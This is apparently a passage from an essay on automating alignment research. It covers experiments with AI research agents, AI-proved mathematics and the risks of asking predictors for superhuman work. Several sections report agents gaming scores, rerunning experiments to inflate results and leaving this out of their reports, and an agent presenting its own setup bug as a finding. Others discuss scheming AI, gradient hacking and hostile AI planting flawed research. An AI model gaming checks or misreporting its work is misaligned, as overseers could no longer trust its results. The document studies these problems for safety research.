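- **Alien mistakes.** An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby tell the model under test what the test is for. Human researchers would rarely do that, so reviewers may not look for it.
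- **More correlated research.** Copies of a model share their weights and training, and therefore many of their errors.
- **Research volume.** Reviewers have more to read and less time for each piece, and connections between many papers are hard to see.
- **Arguments people can't evaluate.** A solution for superintelligence may rely on concepts that humans are unable to follow.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because one overoptimistic assessment could lead people to release a misaligned AI before anybody finds the mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before that. The two positions are compatible if the early failures resemble the later ones, but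 whether they do is itself a hard fuzzy question.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Combining evidence is still a problem even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest that Agent N+1 is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people begin with a 50% probability of scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would have produced equally favourable results. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. A thousand more papers that assume the same theory would leave it at about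 9%, because none of them tests the theory.

Extra researcher hours help here only if somebody spends them on the assumption itself. Real cases are harder because nobody knows all the shared assumptions, and because papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns gradient hacking, all the papers that had ruled it out fail together. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but people then have to trust whoever chose them.

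### Two remedies and their gaps

Since human approval is an unreliable training signal for these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the ability generalises. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before being used to design better ones. But such training is only as good as the existing tests, and people can't measure whether the ability has carried over if they can't judge the new designs.

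The other is scalable oversight, which would split a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of these will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to Agent N+1, but splitting can help as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. The larger gap is in recombining the pieces, because existing methods have no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying new methods on research that people have already completed, so that the right answer is known, but that is too recent to be in the model's training data.

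Clymer relies on generalisation in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He wants to train agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best humans can and to report them honestly. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence, using questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the agents forecast events well and rediscover the main results of alignment research. The graders would have to recognise good ways of investigating hard questions, but wouldn't need to know the answers.

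As a baseline, Clymer suggests training agents to imitate the most reasonable people of every ideological background and letting them debate for a long time. If the imitations are faithful, trusting them is at least as good as trusting those people. A commenter replied that the worrying kind of AI research is subtly bad and hard to distinguish from good work, and that correcting a model's mathematics was often slower than doing it alone. Clymer answered that the training would teach agents to find subtle errors insofar as humans can identify them, which leaves the errors that humans can't identify. He also says the method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned initially.

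How many errors reviewers miss is an empirical question, which Bowkis and colleagues address with an argument rather than a measurement. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving AI safety researchers faulty results without telling them, to see whether they found the flaws, but its author now thinks this design mostly doesn't work.

### Whether human-quality work is easier to judge

Carlsmith thinks evaluating research at the level of top human experts is substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research. People already do it whenever they read a colleague's paper. If humans could solve alignment on their own, they must also be able to recognise a solution one of them has found. Leike similarly expects alignment researchers to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field.

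Readers can normally assume that a human colleague is mostly trying to be right, but they can't assume this of an AI trained to win approval. A pure predictor avoids some of this problem because it learns to forecast what researchers write and gets no reward for pleasing reviewers. Several participants in the discussion of Leike's post made this argument for imitation. An accurate predictor of human researchers would also make human mistakes and use arguments that people can follow, so three of the five reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give would mostly no longer apply. However, if the operators run the predictor ten thousand times and keep whatever reviewers like best, some of the pressure to look good returns.

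NeurIPS papers get 12 hours of reviewing for every 1,000 hours of work. At that rate, one full-time reviewer can keep up with about 83 simulated researchers. If reliable judgement takes 250 hours per paper, the reviewer can keep up with only four. The benefit of adding simulated researchers therefore depends on how quickly people can check the results, and it shrinks if checking requires the long evaluations that Christiano had in mind.

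Lower-quality research isn't always easier to judge. Experts may argue for years about an ordinary paper on the nature of agency, while a computer can check a proof that no human could have found. If a predictor is asked for human-quality research, readers can follow its reasoning, but they may still not agree on its value. Leike observed in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagreed about whether any given piece of human-written conceptual work was real progress.

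## What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

Disagreement over what counts as progress matters much less for problems where a computer can score the result. In 2026, Anthropic's Fellows Program produced two studies of such problems. In both, copies of Anthropic's model Claude proposed methods, trained other models with them and analysed the results with little human help. Anthropic calls such agents automated alignment researchers. The studies are the best evidence so far of how much alignment research can gain from cheap research hours, at least where there is a score to improve.

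### A strong model with a weak teacher

The April study, which Anthropic summarised for a general audience, is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's attempts at good answers. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents future AI systems that know more than the people training them. Ideally, the strong model infers what the answers were meant to teach and outperforms the weak model.

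The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's performance, *s* is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and *c* is its performance after learning from correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 65% after learning from the teacher but 80% after learning from correct answers, the score is 0.25.

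Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, could submit ideas to a server for scoring, and could read the others' findings on a forum. Together they worked for 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training.

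If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, so the result doesn't show that an hour of Claude's research is better than an hour of a person's. But the agents made it affordable to spend 800 hours of skilled labour on a question like this within a week, which nobody would normally do.

The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though even the coding score was about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea and used a fairly simple scoring method, so a better trial might give a better result. Still, Anthropic concluded that the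 agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

Anthropic had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these short hints, all nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 0.7 of the gap, much less than with them. This fits the earlier point that copies of one model repeat one another's attempts. But when the researchers gave more detailed guidance by prescribing a sequence of steps, the agents made much less progress than when they could first test ideas with small experiments of their own.

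Some agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to get a model to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code against some tests instead. Both tricks improve the score without showing how to supervise a stronger model. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which was possible because people knew what the score was supposed to measure.

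### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

In August, Chen and colleagues moved to problems closer to everyday alignment work. They picked ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of sticking to the truth). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

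The score is again the share of a gap that a method closes, here between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve any one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each of the ten failures, the top method outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the check on general abilities was fairly lenient, because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed.

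Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. If all five agents worked throughout, that is 32 agent-hours. At the study's rate of $4 per hour, running the model for that long costs about $130, excluding GPUs for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

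The comparison favored the agents, because they could see their scores and try again while the humans could not. This was a severe handicap for the humans under the scoring rule, since someone who fixes two aspects of sycophancy but slightly worsens a third gets zero and never learns why. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to outscore the best human idea.

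The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, while people contributed only about four ideas for each. If both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four, on average. Some of the winning margin is probably also luck, because the evaluations are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. Under this arrangement, people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

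### Whether the agents needed human direction

A second comparison is fairer to the humans. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and told the agent to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only after a fair try. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both sets performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human directions didn't help either.

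On these problems, having an experienced researcher choose the direction produced no detectable improvement. The human ideas may have made no difference because much of their content was already in the literature, and the agents in both sets had read the same survey of human research. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing that survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the gap, although this was a single run.

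The agents relied on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Their methods became no more varied over a run, but the scores kept rising. This seems to contradict the April study, where varied starting points helped a lot. One plausible explanation is that the literature already contained a workable approach to most of the ten failures, so agents lost little by converging on it. By contrast, the best known methods for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

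Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate how novel the methods were. When the agents weren't pushed toward novelty, their winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, close to 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The researchers then ran agents that had to discard any proposal the language model rated as not novel enough, and the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. Both of these novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

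This result shows that a developer can get less conventional proposals from these agents by asking for many and discarding most of them. It does not show that agents have more original ideas than people. The judge rated methods for fixing a failure that somebody had already defined and measured, and a method can be unusual without changing how anyone thinks about the problem. The human researchers also were not told to discard their less novel ideas.

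### A model that trains its successor

The most ambitious experiment in the August study resembles the plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

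The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. These scores come from Petri, a tool Anthropic uses to measure alignment by having one AI test another. The agent was optimising its Petri results, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave in situations that Petri doesn't produce. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

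This result is encouraging as a single step from one model to a slightly better one. It is weak evidence about later steps, because both models are at a level where people can still read the transcripts and recognise most of the failures. Chen and colleagues list ways such a plan could go wrong, including failures that nobody has a benchmark for.

### Agents in ordinary research work

Most research has no leaderboard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its staff's use of agents more broadly, though mostly for building AI models rather than aligning them. OpenAI estimates that when staff gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those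 months, so some of the increase may be due to researchers learning what to delegate.

The agents' success also varied widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents had a 79% success rate at watching over a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. This is still a lot of help for a team that is short of time. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If the smaller team would then get as much done as the full team does without agents, the agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. The alignment managers' answers in Leike's informal poll a year earlier implied a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3, but the managers worked at a different company and answered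 a slightly different question.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the initial training on text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. So the agents' weakness may not last, and in pretraining it had already begun to shrink within one generation of models.

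Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its staff's work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

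In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person can see the mistake by checking the setup, but probably not by reading the conclusion alone. Running the same experiment a hundred more times would have made the false finding look more solid.

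Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that involve judgement. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six recent models all fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities. So a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that a colleague would have to correct.

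### Whether volume can replace taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. Anthropic suggested, based on the April results, that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. By running many cheap experiments, agents could find what a researcher with excellent taste would have tried early, or succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. The main difficulty would then be evaluating results rather than coming up with ideas.

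For problems like those in the two studies, this seems right. A researcher whose ideas work ten times as often as an agent's needs about a tenth as many attempts. When an attempt takes half an hour on one GPU, an agent team can easily run the extra attempts, since 150 of them take only 75 GPU-hours. But if an attempt takes a week on 100 GPUs, 150 attempts take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and the researcher would save more than two million of them. Chen and colleagues expect something like this to happen in alignment. Some harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

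AI already appears to be speeding up well-measured capabilities work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Rundown AI, METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though this wasn't a controlled experiment. If a large volume of work can substitute for research taste only where results can be scored, capabilities research may benefit more than alignment research.

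Even when results can be scored, making many attempts is not always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. The test compared their work with a method from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, forty times as many as 150 half-hour runs would use, although their individual runs may have been longer.

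Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gains, and only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. It also seems to have copied methods that Sol already had access to. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, knowing that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol left them out. In Chen and colleagues' own study, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases involved the same kind of repetition. Agents that make more attempts have more chances to mistake luck for a discovery, unless somebody retests the best-scoring method on new data.

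The August comparison unfairly favored the agents, because Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best attempt out of many with single attempts by people. This one unfairly favors people, because Owen and Bye compared a single project by each agent with a paper they chose for its success. Many other human projects from the same period presumably achieved less, so the 15% doesn't mean that agents have 15% of a typical researcher's ability to innovate.

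The agents also couldn't fully carry out a good idea when given one, so better taste alone would not have been enough for them. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match its result, as did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

Taste also includes knowing which questions are worth asking and what a surprising result means. Making more attempts helps little with this, because the benefit comes from comparing attempts at the same question. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the questions and decided what to measure. Anthropic hopes agents can eventually help with this too. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents on tasks such as planning a research project, where people can give only unreliable feedback. This is still a hope, because the one method tested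 on Sonnet 4 did not improve the model, but a single test is weak evidence against the idea.

### Agents and predicted researchers

Claude and the GPT models are not pure predictors of human text, because they have had further training. The agents also learned from real experiments, whereas a pure predictor would have to forecast each result unless somebody ran the experiment and added the outcome to the prompt.

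A perfect predictor of the 28 researchers in the August study would have reproduced their proposals, including those that scored zero. To match the agents, its operators would have needed to ask it for many more proposals, test them and feed the results back. That seems feasible for short experiments with a clear score. The predictor would be providing extra hours of research work, and it wouldn't need to write anything a human couldn't.

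The winning methods don't seem to have required better-than-human ideas. For deception, the best human and agent proposals both centered on teaching the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the text is true, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting true statements. An experienced researcher could have thought of this clever refinement, especially after seeing a simpler version fail. On problems like this one, more attempts and quick feedback were enough.

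Epoch's results show that 2026 models often fall short of a competent employee, not that human-quality research would be too weak for the rest of alignment. An accurate prediction of what that employee would do would reflect the employee's judgement. Neither Epoch nor Anthropic tested whether even the best human judgement would be enough for the unscored problems.

The studies bear on the test that Karnofsky set himself in his discussion with Soares, which depends on whether AI's work in alignment lags far behind its work in other sciences. Finding better training recipes for benchmarks that people designed is probably a lesser achievement than proving a famous conjecture, so his condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2023. Soares's explanation for such a lag is that AI systems lack the habits needed to rethink a problem, but a system could have all those habits and still do worse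 in alignment than in mathematics, because alignment gives it so few ways to tell when it is wrong.

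## What AI mathematics shows about hours and insight

AI gets better feedback in mathematics than in almost any other field, so mathematics is a good place to see whether AI adds working hours, new ideas or both. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Once a proof passes, people can agree that it is correct and examine how much work it took and where its ideas came from.

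### Carrying out known arguments

Formalising a proof means writing it in a language like Lean. When a proof already exists, this is mostly labour, because someone has to spell out every step it omits. According to Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem. This theorem is part of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube.

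FormaTheoria, an AI system built mainly at Tsinghua University, formalised that theorem and three others in seven months of 2026. Running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time. The full network of proofs had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long, dividing the work perfectly would have made it about 66 times as fast. So even when the argument is already known, a project can gain far less from parallel work than is possible, though some of the shortfall may reflect how many tasks the system ran at once.

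In early September, the FormaTheoria team still thought a formal proof of the full classification of finite simple groups was a long way off. Axiom Math released one on 26 October. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the formal version, which has about 43.1 million lines. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the formal proof in 11 days.

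In both cases humans had found the argument long before, and the agents supplied the hours of work. Axiom's agents also started from a blueprint of the proof, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The work still took more than transcription. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the published argument for one key result was wrong, although the result is true, so the project had to use a different argument there.

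If alignment had a plan this detailed, with steps a computer could check, AI agents could probably do decades of human work in weeks. The formalisations don't show whether AI could come up with such a plan.

### Finding arguments people had missed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred new results from an internal model that had begun training less than six weeks earlier. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on each question. Including the problems the model failed to solve would raise the amount of computing per success. Even so, these results did not generally need a large team of agents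 or a long effort.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that for a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximation is extremely hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent after looking at OpenAI's paper.

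Proofs in this area often use a "code", a way of writing down an answer with enough redundancy that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz did not recognise either of the standard codes, the long code and the short code, in the AI proof. She described a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and compared it to the work of aliens. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code, so a human proof may also have been possible. Human experts were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three of them hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

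The same release contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which shows a different sort of insight. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, gives a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any size. It is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, and the proof puts those zeros at most 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had expected even this to need new concepts, but the number theorist Alexander Dunn, some of whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

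An example with invented numbers shows why people can miss such a synthesis for decades. Suppose a field has 1,000 techniques and a problem needs one particular combination of three, out of about 166 million possible combinations. A specialist who has mastered 50 techniques can try 19,600 of them, and a hundred specialists whose combinations don't overlap can cover only about 1.2% of the total. Someone who knows all 1,000 techniques can in principle try every combination. Adding specialists closes this gap only slowly, because one person, or a group of people talking to each other, has to know all three techniques.

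This fits Wentworth's view that research is slow because people must search through many possibilities. It also suggests that AI has an advantage in fields where the missing idea is a combination of known ones. Alignment borrows from machine learning, economics, philosophy and several other fields, so some of its missing ideas may be such combinations. A predictor may know all of these fields too, but when it forecasts one specialist's work, it should leave out what that specialist doesn't know.

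### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November. The timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that became the proof's starting point, to 16 November.

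The proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis that uses functions in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, meaning how many times over a function is zero at the same point. For example, *x*² is zero twice over at 0, as differentiating it shows. Nothing so simple works for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an advanced construction from number theory. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million takes a thousand links.

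Alpöge contributed the direction. He wanted to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simpler problem, and he guided the work to a setting where the same combination might succeed. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", partly in an area he had not mastered. The proof is therefore weaker evidence that AI can find an approach alone than the Unique Games proof is. It is better evidence that an expert can pick the direction and AI can come up with many of the ideas needed to get there. In Anthropic's August study, by contrast, human directions made no detectable difference.

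According to Anthropic, an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis failed but unintentionally produced a new partial result about the same function. Soares thinks alignment research depends on being able to drop a line of attack and look for other results worth having. Claude showed this ability on a small scale, but in a field where a new theorem is easy to recognise as progress.

### Beyond human ability, or only beyond what people had done

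Human experts had failed to solve any of these problems for years, and the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, but this doesn't show that no human could have had the missing ideas. Experts have already worked through the quasi-Riemann proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft proof of the full hypothesis, about 900 pages long, without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the draft still has problems, so it may fail.

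Experts were also bad at judging how far away the solutions were. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Much of this error concerned the pace of AI rather than the problem, but it is still a reason to be careful with estimates such as Soares's, of a century for theoretical alignment work.

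Some results also went against expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable classical lookup function could perform any quantum operation efficiently. OpenAI's model proved that it could, though most researchers had expected the opposite. An accurate prediction of what those researchers would write next would probably have included more attempts to prove that it couldn't. The systems behind these results are not pure predictors, so their success doesn't show that a pure predictor would do as well.

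### What the proof checker contributed

Lean provided part of the judgement in these cases by checking proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have needed retraction. AI systems evidently still produce wrong proofs that look good enough to publish. Mathematicians can guard against this by requiring a certificate, but most alignment research has no comparable check, and its central problems may not be well posed yet.

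Checking a proof in Lean also requires less trust in its author than human review usually does, but Lean isn't perfect. Aaronson points out that past bugs let people "prove" that 0 equals 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. This is why mathematicians checked the Riemann proof with more than one program. Such weaknesses would matter much more for a safety proof written by an AI that might be scheming.

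Commentators disagree about how far this ability extends. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding. Neither view is very encouraging for alignment. Yudkowsky adds that one can test whether AI has become better at building AI. If he is right, the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis will speed up capabilities research more than the parts of alignment that lack tests.

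### Solving a problem and understanding it

A few weeks before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) published. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies using them as benchmarks. The medallists call solving problems a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding, according to a summary by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Solving a famous problem used to bring new methods and concepts, which other mathematicians simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing verdicts of "true" or "false" ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

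Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the meaning of "understanding" to change. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups was already too much for any one person to fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may likewise take a community of mathematicians.

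The Riemann proof shows that a proof can be checked well before mathematicians understand it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that he did not understand it yet, although the computer had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had run four computer checks on all 175,187 files by the day after the release and found no errors. A day later, his guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had 265 pages, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. They could need less time, since a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared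 within five days.

An alignment solution that nobody understands could be enough if it came as a theorem whose statement people did understand. Rubinstein's report on the checks includes the five main theorems and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Readers who follow those five statements can rely on the result without reading the other files. A comparable safety theorem would have to define what it means for an AI to do what its users intend, and, as Carlsmith noted, formal methods can't settle whether such a definition is right.

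Using a result safely also takes more understanding in alignment than in number theory. If the Riemann hypothesis is proved, it will stay true, and anyone can use it without following the proof. An alignment method may work for one model and fail for the next because an assumption no longer holds. Developers who don't know why the method worked can't easily tell which changes would break it. They could ask the AI that invented it, but then they would be relying on the kind of system they are trying to make safe.

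How quickly people can gain this understanding probably depends on the kind of idea. The quasi-Riemann proof has familiar ingredients, and experts had begun to explain it within two weeks. But Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without help from AI. If new AI models arrive every few months, a developer may be better off with a method that researchers can follow than with a stronger one that takes them years to understand.

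## Why asking a predictor for superhuman research is risky

Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking a predictor for ambitious work is dangerous. The more impressive the requested work, the more likely the predictor is to forecast the output of an AI, and that AI may be harmful. We can call this simulation risk. For example, a predictor given the opening of a paper as strange as the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would have to estimate who was writing it, and a human mathematician would no longer be the obvious answer.

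### How a request changes the author

In chess, for example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. A predictor that accounts for this will forecast a machine's next move in such a game, even if the prompt never mentions machines.

Ordinary text can have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and the model ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author before the model had written any of the article, it answered "Sophia". The model may have inferred from its own prose that the author was an AI. But this version also had training beyond prediction, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

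The serious danger is that the predictor will forecast research written by a hostile AI. A power-seeking superintelligence could publish alignment research with a hidden flaw and wait for people to rely on it. A predictor can forecast such research even if no such AI exists, as long as it assigns some probability to one having written it. Asking for research that humans would rarely produce raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to forecast harmful superintelligences before anyone builds one.

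Bayes' rule shows how quickly the odds change. Let *q* be the predictor's probability, before any request, that a harmful AI already controls the data it is forecasting. Assume that this AI could fake any observation and would fake the requested one. Let *h* be the chance that humans would produce the requested text if there were no such AI. Then

P(harmful AI | requested text) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*)

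With *q* at 0.1%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Chance that humans would produce the text | Chance that a harmful AI is the author |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

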